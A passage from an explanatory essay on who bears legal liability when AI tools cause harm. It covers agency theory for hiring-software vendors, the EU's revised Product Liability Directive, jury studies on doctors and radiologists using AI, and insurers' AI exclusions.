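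Workday says that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that whether a vendor counts as an agent should depend on what recruiters actually do. The vendor should count as one if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, because it has then in effect made the decision, but not if they treat a recommendation as one piece of evidence among several. Under this test, a vendor would benefit from showing that human review is real, but the best evidence is in its customers' records.

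Recruiters and staffing agencies have operated under such liability for decades, which Chang cites in reply to the objection that it would cripple software companies. Vendors and employers can also divide the cost by contract. That is fair between large companies, but a small employer may have to accept whatever terms the vendor offers. Chang would not extend the theory to a developer that publishes a model for others to download and run, because no employer has delegated anything to the developer.

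In October 2025, California adopted regulations that define an employer's agent in similar terms and explicitly cover decisions made through automated systems. Lin, the state's regulators and Mobley's lawyers therefore agree on the theory, but they are not very independent of one another. The regulators finished their text after Lin's order, and Mobley's lawyers are paid to support her reasoning. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the theory than Chang considers it.

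Nora could not use this theory, because it relies on the words "any agent" in employment statutes. A benefit claimant also could not use it against the company that built an agency's fraud model, unless another statute had similar wording.

### Defective software in the European Union

Nora would have a better claim against the vendor in the EU, at least if the tool goes on sale after 9 December 2026, because the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, would then apply. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Nora would have to prove that the tool was defective and caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. The developer could also be liable if its model was a defective component. The vendor could not use a contract to exclude its liability to her.

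The directive deals with the shortage of evidence in two ways. Once Nora shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the tool was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and Nora shows that the defect or link is likely. The vendor can rebut these presumptions.

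The vendor might reply that a recommended dose is information, which the directive does not count as a product. In 2021 the EU's top court rejected a product liability claim against an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A program that misreads a patient's record looks more like a defective product than a newspaper column does, but courts have not yet applied the new wording to such a case.

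The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. Nora could claim under it for her bleed, but an investor who lost savings or a claimant who wrongly lost a benefit could not. Free and open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, although a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the result.

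Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. A patient generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if her country misses the deadline, she may have to rely on its older law until parliament acts.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some for discrimination and financial loss. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of purely financial harm therefore still depend on each country's ordinary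 rules of proof.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the United States, a jury might decide whether Nora's doctor was careless. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose, and whose patient was then harmed. When the system recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce that risk.

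Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, then decide whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the condition | 50% | 64% |
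| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist got no clear protection when the AI made the same mistake, since the differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. The radiologist looked much worse when the AI disagreed, though telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms weakened this effect in the brain bleed case.

Participants in both studies read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear experts and discuss the evidence. Still, a radiologist who expected such verdicts would have a reason to follow up every mark the software made, including the false ones. Doing so might protect her from a lawsuit but send more healthy patients for scans. A jury that learned only about the mark she ignored could also blame her for the failings of a tool that raised hundreds of false alarms.

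### What professional insurance excludes

Liability insurers pay many of the claims that professionals lose, so an exclusion can leave a client unable to collect a judgment. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including cover for professional errors. It applies to claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, and to a failure to detect material that AI produced. If an accountant with such a policy used AI to draft a tax return, the insurer could refuse to pay for an error that the accountant might have made anyway.

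Other exclusions are narrower. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which cover risks such as injuries on a business's premises, not to professional cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no plans to do so at that time. Many professional policies don't mention AI, so cover depends on whether their ordinary wording fits the claim.

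Insurers have reason to worry about many clients using the same model, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose 10,000 clinics each have a 1% chance of a claim each year. If their mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. If all the clinics use one model, and a single fault would harm a patient at each of them, the insurer faces a 1% chance of 10,000 claims at once. The average is still 100 claims a year, but the insurer would need far more money in reserve.

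Some insurers sell separate cover for this risk. In 2025 the company Armilla began offering a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Insurers selling such policies have a reason to test the tool first and charge more if it is unreliable. But the policy covers the deployer, and a patient like Nora would still have to prove her claim before it paid for her injury.
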